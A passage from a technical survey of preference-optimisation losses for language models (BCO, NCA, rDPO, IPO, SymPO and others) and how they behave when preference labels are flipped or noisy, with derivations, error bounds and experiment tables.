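The proof of the bound pairs a good answer with a bad answer to the same prompt, but users rate answers to their own questions, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down may come from different prompts. Suppose coding questions account for 80 per cent of the thumbs-down and 20 per cent of the thumbs-up. The classifier can then reduce its loss by lowering the reward of every recorded answer to a coding question, even the good ones.

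The usual remedy is to weight each bad answer by how common its kind of prompt is among good answers, divided by how common it is among bad ones. Here the weight is 0.2/0.8 = ¼ for coding questions and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for everything else, which gives both sets the same mix of prompts. In practice, a second classifier must estimate these ratios. The first version of BCO, from 2024, included such weights, but the version Jung and colleagues published at ACL in 2025 omits them. The weights also magnify some labelling errors. In this example, one mistaken thumbs-down on a non-coding answer counts as much as sixteen on coding answers.

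Converting ratings into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels creates errors even when every rating is right. For one experiment, Jung and colleagues took 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2 in which the two answers had different helpfulness scores. They gave a thumbs-up to answers with the top score of 4 and a thumbs-down to all others. At most one answer in each pair could score 4, and 38.65 per cent of all answers got a thumbs-up, so about 77 per cent of the pairs had one thumbs-up and 23 per cent had none. In the pairs with none, BCO pushes down the better answer along with the worse one.

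Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, personalise a model by labelling one user's writing as good and other people's writing as bad. Many of the "bad" labels are bound to be misleading, because much of what other people write would suit that user too. With Mistral-7B, BCO scored slightly lower on all five tasks than ordinary fine-tuning on the user's own writing, measured by how many words the output shared with what the user really wrote. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between users, and BCO and KTO did get worse when the "bad" examples came from people who wrote most like the target user. But both methods also trailed ordinary fine-tuning when those examples came from the least similar people, so overlap is probably not the whole explanation.

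Their correction resembles rDPO. If a share ρ of the bad set is really good, the corrected loss for bad answers is

[loss of the bad set labelled bad − ρ × loss of the good set labelled bad] / (1 − ρ).

On average, the subtraction removes what the mislabelled answers contributed. But a flexible model can drive this estimate below zero by memorising the data. The same weakness leaves rDPO's loss without a minimum. Ma and colleagues therefore replace any negative value with zero, and the corrected method beat BCO on all five tasks. The correction handles only good answers mislabelled as bad, because it assumes that every good label is right.

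### NCA as a guessing game

NCA starts from RLHF's ideal policy, π_opt in the first section, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(s/α)/Z. Chen and colleagues write α for the weight of the KL penalty and keep β for the scale of the implicit reward.

Imagine tossing a fair coin and drawing an answer from the ideal policy if it lands heads, or from the reference policy if it lands tails. Someone who sees only the answer and its score has to guess which policy produced it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the ideal policy is

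π_opt / (π_opt + π_ref) = σ(log[π_opt / π_ref]) = σ(s/α − log Z).

NCA makes this guess with the policy in training, using σ(r) with r = log[π/π_ref]. The cross-entropy loss is

−(average of log σ(r) over answers from π_opt) − (average of log σ(−r) over answers from π_ref).

It is lowest when the guess is right for every answer, and then π equals π_opt.

Nobody can sample from π_opt, but an average over its answers equals an average over the reference policy's answers in which each counts exp(s/α)/Z times. With K scored answers to a prompt, the average of exp(s/α) over those answers estimates Z. The term log σ(r) for answer i then gets the weight exp(s_i/α) / Σ_j exp(s_j/α), its share of the total, and log σ(−r) gets 1/K. For a preference pair K is 2, and shrinking α to zero gives the chosen answer the whole share:

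**NCA loss = −log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l).**

One term raises the chosen answer's reward, another restrains it, and the last lowers the rejected answer's reward. Jung and colleagues print this loss without the minus signs inside σ, and that version would decrease as the rejected answer became more likely.

The guarantee that NCA finds the ideal policy rests on two conditions that training doesn't meet. The answers must come from the reference policy, but those in UltraFeedback, one of the datasets that Chen and colleagues use, come from various other models. And r must be the plain log-ratio, but the training code multiplies it by β. At β = 0.1, correct guesses would require the policy's ratio to π_ref to equal the tenth power of π_opt/π_ref for every answer, and the policy's probabilities would then add up to more than one. The pairwise loss is still well defined, but the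 guarantee applies to an idealised version of it.

### InfoNCA and the link to DPO

InfoNCA, which Chen and colleagues derive alongside NCA, uses a different task. One of K answers to a prompt comes from the ideal policy, the rest come from the reference policy, and the task is to identify which is which. Z is the same for every candidate, so it cancels, and the probability that answer i came from the ideal policy is exp(s_i/α) / Σ_j exp(s_j/α). The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and those computed from the implicit rewards, exp(r_i) / Σ_j exp(r_j).

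When there are two answers and α shrinks to zero, the better answer gets a probability of 1 and InfoNCA's loss becomes −log σ(r_w − r_l), which is the DPO loss. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change either loss, so neither DPO nor InfoNCA penalizes an equal fall in both rewards. In NCA, Z doesn't cancel, so it fixes the level of each reward, and the best answer's target can't be negative.

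With two answers and a positive α, InfoNCA is DPO with a soft label. Its target reward margin is (s_w − s_l)/α, so it works like cDPO with a flip rate that depends on how far apart the scores are.

### Many labels, some of them flipped

Neither the BCO paper nor the NCA paper analyses flipped labels, so the optima below are derived from the printed losses. There is little experimental evidence to check them against. For example, *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flips up to 40 per cent of labels but compares its method with DPO, cDPO, IPO, rDPO and another DPO variant, not with BCO or NCA.

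Suppose a share q of the recorded labels on a pair favour answer A over B, and neither answer appears in any other pair.

- Under BCO, A counts as good in a share q of cases, so the best classifier has σ(r_A − δ) = q. For B the share is 1 − q. The gap between the rewards is 2 log[q/(1 − q)], twice DPO's.
- Under NCA, the term log σ(r_A) has an average weight of q, while log σ(−r_A) has a weight of ½ whichever way each label went. The loss is lowest at r_A = log(2q), and by the same argument r_B = log(2(1 − q)). The gap is log[q/(1 − q)], the same as DPO's.

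The table applies these formulas to a pair where everyone prefers A but a share ε of the labels is flipped, so q = 1 − ε. At β = 0.1, the margin h is ten times the reward gap.

| Flip rate ε | DPO gap | BCO gap | NCA gap | NCA, reward of A | NCA, reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite | +0.69 | no lower limit |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 2.20 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 1.39 | +0.47 | −0.92 |
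| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.41 | +0.18 | −0.22 |

BCO's gaps are twice the size of DPO's at the same β, whether the labels are clean or noisy, so their size doesn't show that BCO withstands flips better. In the earlier example, where flips cut the share of labels for A from 90 to 74 per cent, BCO's gap falls from 4.39 to 2.09 and DPO's from 2.20 to 1.05. Both gaps shrink by the same proportion, and DPO would match BCO's gap if its β were halved, so it is a coincidence that BCO's gap on noisy labels is close to DPO's on clean ones. Comparing BCO with DPO at the same β therefore has the same flaw as comparing IPO with DPO that way.

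NCA doesn't correct the gap either, but it lets us see how flipped labels change each answer's reward. In the same example, A's reward drops from 0.59 to 0.39, while B's rises from −1.61 to −0.65. With many labels per pair, the main effect of flips is to make the worse answer more likely than it should be.

When preferences on a pair are evenly divided, q is one half and NCA's targets are both zero, so each answer should keep the probability it had under the reference policy. Under DPO, only the ratio of the two probabilities should stay the same.

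Jung and colleagues acknowledge that minimising an upper bound need not minimise the original loss, and the doubling of BCO's gap shows that here it doesn't, even with unlimited clean labels. If an answer appears in several pairs, BCO's target depends on how often that answer wins overall, so the target, like IPO's, changes with the opponents that the dataset includes.

### One label, possibly wrong

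On a pair labelled only once, BCO keeps pushing the chosen answer's reward above δ and the rejected answer's below it, with no finite target for either, so the overfitting described for DPO applies fully to BCO. BCO's push also fades more slowly than DPO's. As the reward gap grows from 0 to 2, DPO's gradient weight falls from 0.50 to 0.12, while BCO's, with δ midway between the two rewards, falls to 0.27.

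NCA does limit the chosen answer's reward. The two terms that contain r_w balance when σ(r_w) = 2/3, or r_w = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The 2 in ln 2 comes from having two answers. If the ideal policy could produce only those two, equally likely at first, it could at most double the probability of one of them. With K answers and the same hard choice of a winner, the limit is ln K. At β = 0.1, a reward of 0.69 lets the policy make the chosen answer about a thousand times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so the limit is loose for a long answer.

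NCA limits r_w, the chosen answer's reward, but not r_l, the rejected answer's. The rejected answer's loss term, −½ log σ(−r_l), keeps shrinking as r_l falls, so the best fit gives that answer a probability of zero, as under DPO. When the label is wrong, training suppresses the better answer. The limit on r_w does not weaken this suppression. With r_w at its limit and r_l at −3, the downward push on the rejected answer is 0.024 under both NCA and DPO.

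A wrong label can also pull hard against what the model has learned from other pairs. Like DPO and IPO, both losses are convex in the rewards, so the pull never weakens as the model disagrees more strongly with the label. BCO's pull on each answer can nearly double from its starting value. NCA's upward pull on a wrongly chosen answer can nearly quadruple, from 0.25 to almost 1.

KTO's gradient for an answer labelled good contains a factor σ(r) that BCO's lacks. With both methods' reference points at zero, BCO's weight on such an answer with a reward of −3 is 0.95, up from 0.50 at the start, while KTO's is 0.05, down from 0.25. Jung and colleagues count this against KTO, since the model has most to learn from good answers with low rewards. With noisy labels, however, these answers are also the most likely to be mislabelled, and *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust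 Model Alignment* recommends the redescending property, in which the weight shrinks on extreme examples. Which effect matters more depends on whether the label or the model is more often right when they disagree.

So neither BCO nor NCA corrects for flipped labels, and BCO doesn't protect against overfitting either. BCO is worth using when only thumbs-up and thumbs-down data exist. NCA protects against overfitting only on the chosen side. That may be the more useful side for a developer who wants to keep the model close to its chosen answers, as with worked solutions in mathematics, but it does little for good answers that annotators rejected by mistake.

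NCA's loss for scored answers could put a lower limit on the worse answer's reward. If the scores give the better answer a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2, a single rating of the pair sets reward targets of +0.47 and −0.92, the same targets that many labels would set if a fifth of them were flipped. A one-point lead in score produces those weights when α is about 0.72. Chen and colleagues tried values of α from 0.01 to 3.33, found that performance depended more on β, and set α to 0.01 by default. At that setting, a one-point lead gives the lower-scored answer a weight of about e^(−100), so the scored loss puts practically no lower limit on that answer's reward either.

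## Theory: how much extra data noisy labels require

With unlimited labels, random flips shrink the target margins of DPO and IPO, and a developer who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage. Real datasets are limited, so it also matters how much less useful each label is when some are wrong. Finite-sample guarantees address this by bounding the trained policy's error under assumptions about the data and the model. The bound holds with high probability, say 95 per cent, over the random draw of the dataset, and it shrinks as the number of pairs n grows. Most of these guarantees leave out constant factors, so they show how the error scales with n and the flip rate ε, but not how many pairs a project needs.

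### The cost of a known flip rate

Many annotators judge a single pair, and each recorded label has probability ε of being flipped. If a share p̃ of the recorded labels favour A, the estimate of the true preference for A is (p̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Dividing by 1 − 2ε magnifies the sampling error in p̃. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so on an evenly divided pair, matching the precision of noise-free labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many.

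Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound for rDPO, the DPO loss corrected so that flips cancel on average, that scales in the same way when the labels are spread over many pairs. The distance between the trained parameters and those of the optimal policy is at most of order

**1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)**,

where d is the number of parameters. Setting ε to zero gives the bound for DPO on clean labels, so rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy pairs to reach the same bound.

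| Flip rate ε | Error bound multiplied by | Data multiplied by | Noisy pairs worth 10,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 15,600 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 27,800 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 62,500 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The agreement figures given earlier imply flip rates of 11 to 31 per cent if all disagreement comes from random errors. At those rates, training needs 1.6 to 7 times as much data as it would with clean labels. Cutting the flip rate from 40 to 30 per cent helps as much as quadrupling the dataset.

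The formula also suggests that an annotation budget is better spent on labelling new pairs than on relabelling the same ones, although repeated labels help to estimate ε. At ε = 0.2, a majority vote of three annotators is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. Counting all three votes, matching a clean dataset then takes 4.8 labels for every clean one, compared with 2.8 if each label goes to a new pair.

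The table compares two upper bounds, and the number of extra labels actually needed can be higher. When 99 per cent of people prefer A, clean labels are nearly unanimous, so a few are enough to estimate the preference well. Flipped labels remove that advantage. At ε = 0.2, matching the accuracy of clean labels takes 2.8 times as many labels if people are evenly divided, 5.9 times if 90 per cent prefer A, and 46 times if 99 per cent do.

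### What the rDPO theorem assumes

The developer has to know ε. Suppose errors reverse 20 per cent of labels but the developer assumes 10 per cent. If one response in a pair has 90 per cent support, it will get about 74 per cent of the noisy labels, and the correction will raise this to only 80 per cent, however many labels there are.

The parameters and the model's outputs must also have fixed limits, because the error bound divides by the sigmoid's lowest slope within the margins those limits allow. The slope falls from 0.25 at βh = 0, where it is steepest, to 0.007 at βh = 5. Allowing margins that large makes the error bound 38 times worse than the steepest slope would. It also makes the data requirement about 1,400 times larger, whereas a flip rate of 0.4 makes it only 25 times larger.

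The policy has to be log-linear, meaning an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt. For a language model, Chowdhury and colleagues equate this with training only the last layer. Their theorem also covers neural networks, but the bound then has an extra term that doesn't shrink as n grows.

The last condition, coverage, requires the reference policy's answers to vary in every direction that the features can take. The theorem then converts the error in the parameters into a bound on lost reward. If the sample misses some directions, the bound gains a term of order (d/n)^(1/4), and halving that term takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times.

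### Uncorrected losses early in training

Im and Li study how well ordinary losses cope with uncorrected label flips. They analyse DPO, IPO and SLiC (which uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − βh)), all from the family that Tang and colleagues describe. They measure error as the share of new, correctly labelled pairs on which the trained model's margin has the wrong sign. Their analysis covers the first steps of training rather than the policy that minimises the loss, because developers usually stop fine-tuning well before reaching that policy.

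The analysis treats each prompt as a point on a sphere. The point is the language model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next token. The points form two clusters, and the right answer is one token for the first cluster and a different token for the second.

Because each loss weighs all pairs equally before training, the first update depends only on the difference between the average positions of the points with each label. Flips multiply the expected difference by 1 − 2ε but leave the random scatter about as large, so more samples are needed to get the update's direction nearly right. The number required grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. The requirement for rDPO depends on ε in the same way, so the extra data is needed because of the flips, not because of rDPO's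 correction for them.

If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error stays exponentially small for every flip rate up to

½ − O((2 + γ)/γ × √(log N / N)),

where N is the number of samples. Past that limit the guarantee lapses, and close to ε = ½ the error climbs towards 50 per cent in nearly a straight line. This follows from a symmetry. Reversing every label reverses every prediction, so the error at a flip rate of 1 − ε is one minus the error at ε. The same results hold, with small adjustments, for labels that are uncertain rather than wrong.

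The theorem gives no reason to prefer IPO to DPO, since their first updates point the same way. Its formal conditions are also far stricter than "tight and far apart" suggests. If φ is half the angle between the cluster centres, cos φ must be below γ/(5(γ + 2)), which is always less than 1/5, so the centres must be at least 157 degrees apart, almost opposite each other. The proof also needs tan φ to be at most √(log N), and both conditions can hold only if N exceeds about 26 billion. The theorem also limits training time so tightly that, for DPO, βh can't move more than about 0.01 from zero, which leaves every predicted preference between 49.7 and 50.3 per cent.

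The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. In simulations with 200 to 2,000 points in 512 dimensions, Im and Li trained a linear model 100 times for each setting. Under all three losses, the model stayed accurate at higher flip rates when the clusters were tighter or there were more samples.

They then trained every layer of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements from Anthropic's evaluation datasets, flipping up to half of the labels. One set tests for a "desire to remove safety precautions" and the other for willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents that can't communicate. The second set's clusters were further apart, and accuracy on it held up with more labels flipped. Three Llama models ranked in the same order on separation and robustness, with the instruction-tuned 8B model highest and a 3B model lowest. Past a certain separation, further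 gains were small.

These clusters were far from opposite. In Llama-3.1-8B the centres were 5.1 units apart for the first behaviour and 18.3 for the second, while the hidden states had an average length of about 140. If both measurements use the same scale, the centres were only about 2 and 8 degrees apart. The pattern therefore holds well outside the conditions of the proof, so it is more useful in practice but mostly unexplained. The evidence also covers only two behaviours, three models and answers of at most six tokens.

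Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training and, if it is small, choosing a noise-robust loss. They expect the theorem to hold when flip rates vary between samples, with the average rate replacing ε. This extension is reasonable if the errors are unrelated to a sample's position. It wouldn't cover annotators who mostly misjudge long or technical answers, because their errors would shift one cluster's average more than the other's.

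### Losses that flips leave unchanged

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h) is the same for every h. Random flips don't move the minimum of a symmetric loss, so using one doesn't require knowing ε. The losses of DPO and IPO aren't symmetric, because for both of them ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h) varies with h.

| Loss | ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h) | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, −log σ(βh) | log(2 + e^(βh) + e^(−βh)) | No |
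| IPO, (h − t)² with t = 1/(2β) | 2h² + 2t² | No |
| Sigmoid loss, σ(−βh) | 1 | Yes |

For DPO and IPO, the sum of the losses at margins h and −h, ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h), is lowest at h = 0. On average, flipping labels at random with probability ε multiplies the loss by 1 − 2ε and adds ε times this sum, which acts like a penalty on large margins. IPO's penalty is quadratic, like its loss, so a smaller β can cancel it exactly.

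Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, apply symmetric losses to the implicit rewards and call the method SymPO. They prove that a policy improves on the reference policy if its implicit rewards rank all answers in the true order. This holds because the gain in average true reward equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between an answer's true reward and the factor by which training changes its probability. The covariance is positive if both rank the answers in the same order.

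This guarantee assumes unlimited data and doesn't specify the size of the improvement. Even with a symmetric loss, noisy labels are less informative than clean ones. Flips multiply the difference in loss between a good policy and a bad one by 1 − 2ε but leave each label about as random, so telling the two apart should again take roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data. Nishimori and colleagues report that SymPO matched or beat existing robust methods in experiments with high noise.

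*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, a 2025 preprint, proves that asymmetric noise is equivalent to symmetric noise by swapping the two answers in half the pairs at random. In its example, the first answer is better in 80 per cent of pairs. Those labels never flip, while the rest flip half the time. After the swaps, the flip rate is 10 per cent whether the first or second answer is better.

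Swapping can't remove errors that depend on the answers themselves, such as the bias towards length described earlier. The preprint's motivating example of asymmetric noise is another such case: an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 80 per cent of pairs, and the annotator labels all of those correctly but mislabels 40 per cent of the others. A model that always prefers GPT-4 disagrees with 12 per cent of the recorded labels and 20 per cent of the true preferences. A second model that gets every GPT-3 win right and 10 per cent of the GPT-4 wins wrong disagrees with 16 per cent of the recorded labels but only 8 per cent of the true preferences. The worse model therefore scores better on the noisy labels, even though the error rate is a symmetric loss. A model flexible enough to fit both groups of pairs could still learn the true preferences,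 because most labels in each group are correct.

### Squaring probabilities instead of log-ratios

In *SquareχPO* (2025), Zhou, Wu and colleagues propose another square loss, easily confused with IPO's. IPO squares the distance between the log-ratio h and its target, so its loss has no upper limit. SquareχPO squares the distance between the predicted preference σ(βh) and the label, 1 or 0, so the loss on a pair never exceeds 1. Forecasters call this the Brier score, which dates from 1950. The table shows each loss on a label that the model contradicts, with IPO's loss multiplied by β² to put them on a common scale.

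| βh | DPO | IPO | Square on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 0.78 |
| −5 | 5.0 | 30 | 0.99 |
| −10 | 10 | 110 | 1.00 |

Because the loss levels off, its gradient shrinks when the model strongly contradicts a label. At βh = −5 the gradient is about 5 per cent of its starting value, so this loss is redescending, unlike those of DPO and IPO. However, for a pair labelled only once, the loss has no minimum at any finite βh, since it keeps falling as σ(βh) approaches 1. Zhou and colleagues clip βh at a fixed limit, beyond which the loss stops changing.

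The χ in the name refers to χPO, a 2024 variant of DPO that replaces log u with u + log u, where u is the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The extra u discourages very large increases in any answer's probability relative to the reference policy. It also weakens the coverage condition, so the data must cover only the answers of the policy chosen for comparison, such as the best one, rather than those of every policy that training might consider.

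Zhou and colleagues consider two sources of wrong labels. The first is deliberate. To protect annotators' privacy, a system can flip each label at random before storing it, so that no stored label reveals what a person chose. The flip rate is 1/(1 + e^η), where a smaller η means more privacy. At η = 1 it is 27 per cent. Here the developer does know the flip rate, and multiplying each label, written as +1 or −1, by c = 1/(1 − 2ε) corrects for it on average. The second source is corruption, in which a share α of the labels comes from an arbitrary and unknown source. If the corruption happens first, the policy loses reward of order at most

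c × √(log|Π| / n) + √α,

multiplied by a constant that depends on coverage and the range of rewards. |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, and for log-linear policies its logarithm is roughly d. The first term gives the familiar cost of c² times the data, or 4.7 times at η = 1. More data doesn't reduce the second term. With 1 per cent of labels corrupted, √α is already 0.1.

If the corruption comes after the privacy step, √α becomes √(αc) because the correction magnifies the corrupted labels. When the corruption comes first, the random flips weaken its effect before the correction scales it back up.

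For random label flips at a known rate, Zhou and colleagues improve on the rDPO theorem. Their error bound shrinks as 1/√n, without the rDPO theorem's slower term, and it also goes to zero for neural networks. The proof still assumes that the policy class includes the optimal policy and that training finds the exact minimum of a non-convex loss. When true rewards range from 0 to R, the bound's constant grows as e^(2R), which is about 400 at R = 3. Zhou and colleagues leave comprehensive experiments to future work.

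### Curvature and the choice between DPO and IPO

One theoretical argument favours the square loss of IPO over DPO. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, bound the KL divergence between a loss's ideal policy and the trained one. The bound is tighter when the loss curves more sharply around its minimum, because a policy with nearly the lowest loss must then have nearly the right margins. IPO's curvature is constant, while DPO's shrinks as margins grow and is 38 times smaller at βh = 5 than at βh = 0. In a small summarisation experiment, IPO outperformed DPO, as the theory predicts.

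The advantage should be largest for lopsided preferences, but most pairs in preference datasets are close, and DPO's loss also has good curvature there. The theorem measures each loss against its own ideal policy, so it doesn't establish which ideal policy is better.

For each loss, a single policy has to fit the preferences on all pairs at once. Agarwal and colleagues' condition for the square loss is that 2p − 1 equals a difference between two scores. They don't analyse flipped labels, but a condition of this form still holds after uniform flips. Flipping labels at rate ε multiplies 2p − 1 by 1 − 2ε on every pair, so scores shrunk by the same factor still fit. DPO needs the log-odds to be such a difference, and flips generally break that condition. But the square loss's condition often fails even on clean labels. If 90 per cent of people prefer a to b and 90 per cent prefer b to c, the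 condition implies that 130 per cent prefer a to c.

### Where large language models fall outside the assumptions

The most obvious problem is the number of parameters, d. In a model with 4,096 numbers in its last hidden state, the last layer has 4,096 weights for every token in the vocabulary. The weights for 42 tokens already outnumber the 170,000 pairs in Anthropic's dataset. When d is larger than the number of pairs, n, the data can't cover every direction in parameter space, so the faster rate for rDPO doesn't apply, and √(d/n) exceeds 1. Fine-tuning may use far fewer directions than there are parameters, but the theorems don't measure how many.

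Poor coverage also increases the amount of data needed. In the bound for SquareχPO, the data requirement is proportional to the ratio of an answer's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the comparison policy's answers. If that ratio is typically about 150, a difference of 5 in log-probability, the bound requires about 150 times as much data as it would if the two policies were identical. Much larger differences can easily build up over hundreds of tokens.

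These bounds are so loose that training can succeed even where they give no guarantee. In the film-review test of Chowdhury and colleagues, the training set had 10,000 pairs with 40 per cent of labels flipped, which by the formula carry as much information as 400 clean pairs. rDPO still reached the same reward as DPO trained on clean labels. Learning to write a positive review probably takes little preference data, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that need more than 400 clean pairs.

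## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so researchers comparing losses usually add errors of their own. They choose a flip rate ε and swap the chosen and rejected answers in each training pair with that probability. They then train one model per loss on the altered data and test every model the same way. Some measure preference accuracy on unaltered pairs, while others ask a judge to compare the models' answers. These measures can rank the losses differently because preference accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin h, while a model's answers depend on how far training has moved the model.

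An experimenter who adds the flips also knows ε and can give cDPO and rDPO the correct value, unlike a developer with real data. But if the dataset already contains errors, the added flips combine with them. If 20 per cent of the original labels are wrong at random, flipping 40 per cent of all labels makes the error rate 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 44 per cent.

### Film reviews with 40 per cent of labels flipped

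In 2024, Chowdhury and colleagues avoided this complication by using a program to label preferences. They took the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of film reviews from the IMDb website. A version of gpt2-large, a small language model from 2019, completed each opening four ways, giving six possible pairs. A sentiment classifier scored the completed reviews, and the more positive review in each pair became the chosen answer. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, using 10,000 for training and 2,000 for evaluation.

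They then flipped each label with a probability of 40 per cent and trained gpt2-large with each loss for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs. The classifier that had produced the labels also scored the trained models' reviews, so the test had an exact standard of correctness. The table shows the mean score at three points in training.

| Loss | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps | Standard deviation at 1,000 steps |
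|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The standard deviations measure how much scores vary between individual reviews, not uncertainty about the mean. They are close to what scores of only 0 or 1 would produce. For example, if 88 per cent of reviews scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the standard deviation would be 0.32. It therefore seems that DPO's model wrote a negative review about one time in eight and rDPO's model almost never did.

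rDPO's lead is large and appears at every checkpoint. The differences between the other losses are less reliable. The paper reports no repeat runs, and DPO's own score fell from 0.93 to 0.72 and then recovered to 0.88, a much bigger swing than its final lead of 0.06 over IPO. At 400 steps, IPO was ahead.

The test also favours losses that move the model far from the reference policy, because it measures only sentiment. A model that answered every prompt with the same very positive sentence could score 0.99 too, and the paper doesn't report how far each model moved.

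### The order of the results fits the target margins

The classifier always prefers the more positive review, so flipping 40 per cent of the labels leaves 60 per cent correct. With unlimited labels and β = 0.1, the margin that minimises each loss is infinite for rDPO, 10 for SLiC, 4.1 for DPO, 1.0 for IPO and 0.8 for cDPO. SLiC's value is 1/β because, when most labels are correct, its hinge loss keeps falling until β times the margin reaches 1. The values for rDPO and cDPO assume that both losses use the true flip rate.

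The final scores follow almost the same order, except that IPO and cDPO, which finished 0.01 apart, change places. Chowdhury and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it suggests that the test mostly measured how far each loss let the policy move.

However, the target margins can't fully explain the sizes of the scores. A margin of 4.1 multiplies the odds of a positive review over a negative one by about 60. If the starting model wrote both kinds equally often, DPO should have produced about 98 per cent positive reviews, but it produced 88 per cent.

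### Reward models and dialogue

Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the film-review test with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm most often used in RLHF. They applied the noise corrections to the reward model, then trained the policy on its scores. The final mean was 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Label smoothing helped here, although cDPO, which applies the same smoothing directly to the policy, scored below DPO. Smoothing therefore isn't harmful in itself, but the scores are so widely spread that further runs are needed to confirm the improvement from 0.78 to 0.87.

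They also trained dialogue models on Anthropic's data without flipping any labels. Since the true noise rate was unknown, they tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 in rDPO and kept 0.1, which gave the best preference accuracy on test pairs. The table gives each loss's percentage improvement in win rate over the starting model, measured against the dataset's chosen answers.

| Loss | gpt2-large, judged by Llama-2-13B-chat | Llama-2-7B, judged by GPT-4 |
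|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3 | 39.2 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3 | 51.2 |

rDPO came first with both models, but the procedure gave it an advantage. The researchers chose ε for rDPO and then used that value for cDPO without tuning it separately. And since they didn't know which labels were wrong, the result can't show that rDPO won by correcting errors. At ε = 0.1, it also pushes every pair harder than DPO does, whether or not the label is right.

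### Flip rates from 0 to 40 per cent

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader comparison and introduces Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs with labels to which the model assigns low probability. Wu, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, then trained it with each loss for one pass through the preference pairs, keeping β at 0.1. The table shows preference accuracy, in per cent, on the test pairs.

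| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 61.28 | 58.54 | 55.23 |
| cDPO | 63.48 | 61.48 | 58.69 | 55.31 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.53 | 60.56 | 57.11 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 64.19 | 62.65 | 58.83 |

On this measure, IPO reached 61.45 per cent with 30 per cent of labels flipped, ahead of DPO, cDPO and rDPO and behind only Dr. DPO. Wu and colleagues report that IPO beat DPO consistently, by an average of 3.78 per cent. If that figure is relative, like the other gains in their results, the gain is a little over two percentage points.

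DPO tolerated moderate noise. Its accuracy dropped by 2.4 points when the flip rate rose from 0 to 20 per cent and by another 6 points between 20 and 40 per cent. Im and Li found a similar pattern, in which accuracy drops little at first and then falls faster.

The flips also lowered the scores of every loss in the table by a similar amount. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 40 per cent, DPO lost 8.4 points, cDPO 8.2, Dr. DPO 7.4 and rDPO 7.3. Dr. DPO led DPO by 3.6 points at the highest flip rate, but it was already 2.6 points ahead with no added flips. Wu and colleagues take that initial lead as a sign that Anthropic's labels already contain errors. That is possible, but a method that trains better on any data would show the same lead.

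Errors in the test labels also make the losses look more alike than they are. If a fifth of those labels were wrong at random, a model that ranked every pair correctly would score only 80 per cent, and DPO's 63.6 per cent would correspond to about 73 per cent on correct labels. The difference in accuracy between any two losses would shrink by two fifths, so a 5-point gap would be measured as 3 points.

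### Win rates don't always fall

Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the dataset's chosen answers. They repeated the evaluation at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the generated text is). Each entry in the table gives the win rate in per cent, first without added flips and then with 40 per cent of labels flipped.

| Loss | Main evaluation | Temperature 0.7 |
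|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.4 → 49.0 | 48.3 → 48.5 |
| cDPO | 51.5 → 45.7 | 48.0 → 46.1 |
| IPO | 50.8 (no flips) | 51.2 → 52.4 |
| rDPO | 52.2 → 53.5 | not included |
| Dr. DPO | 56.7 → 61.7 | 53.6 → 56.7 |

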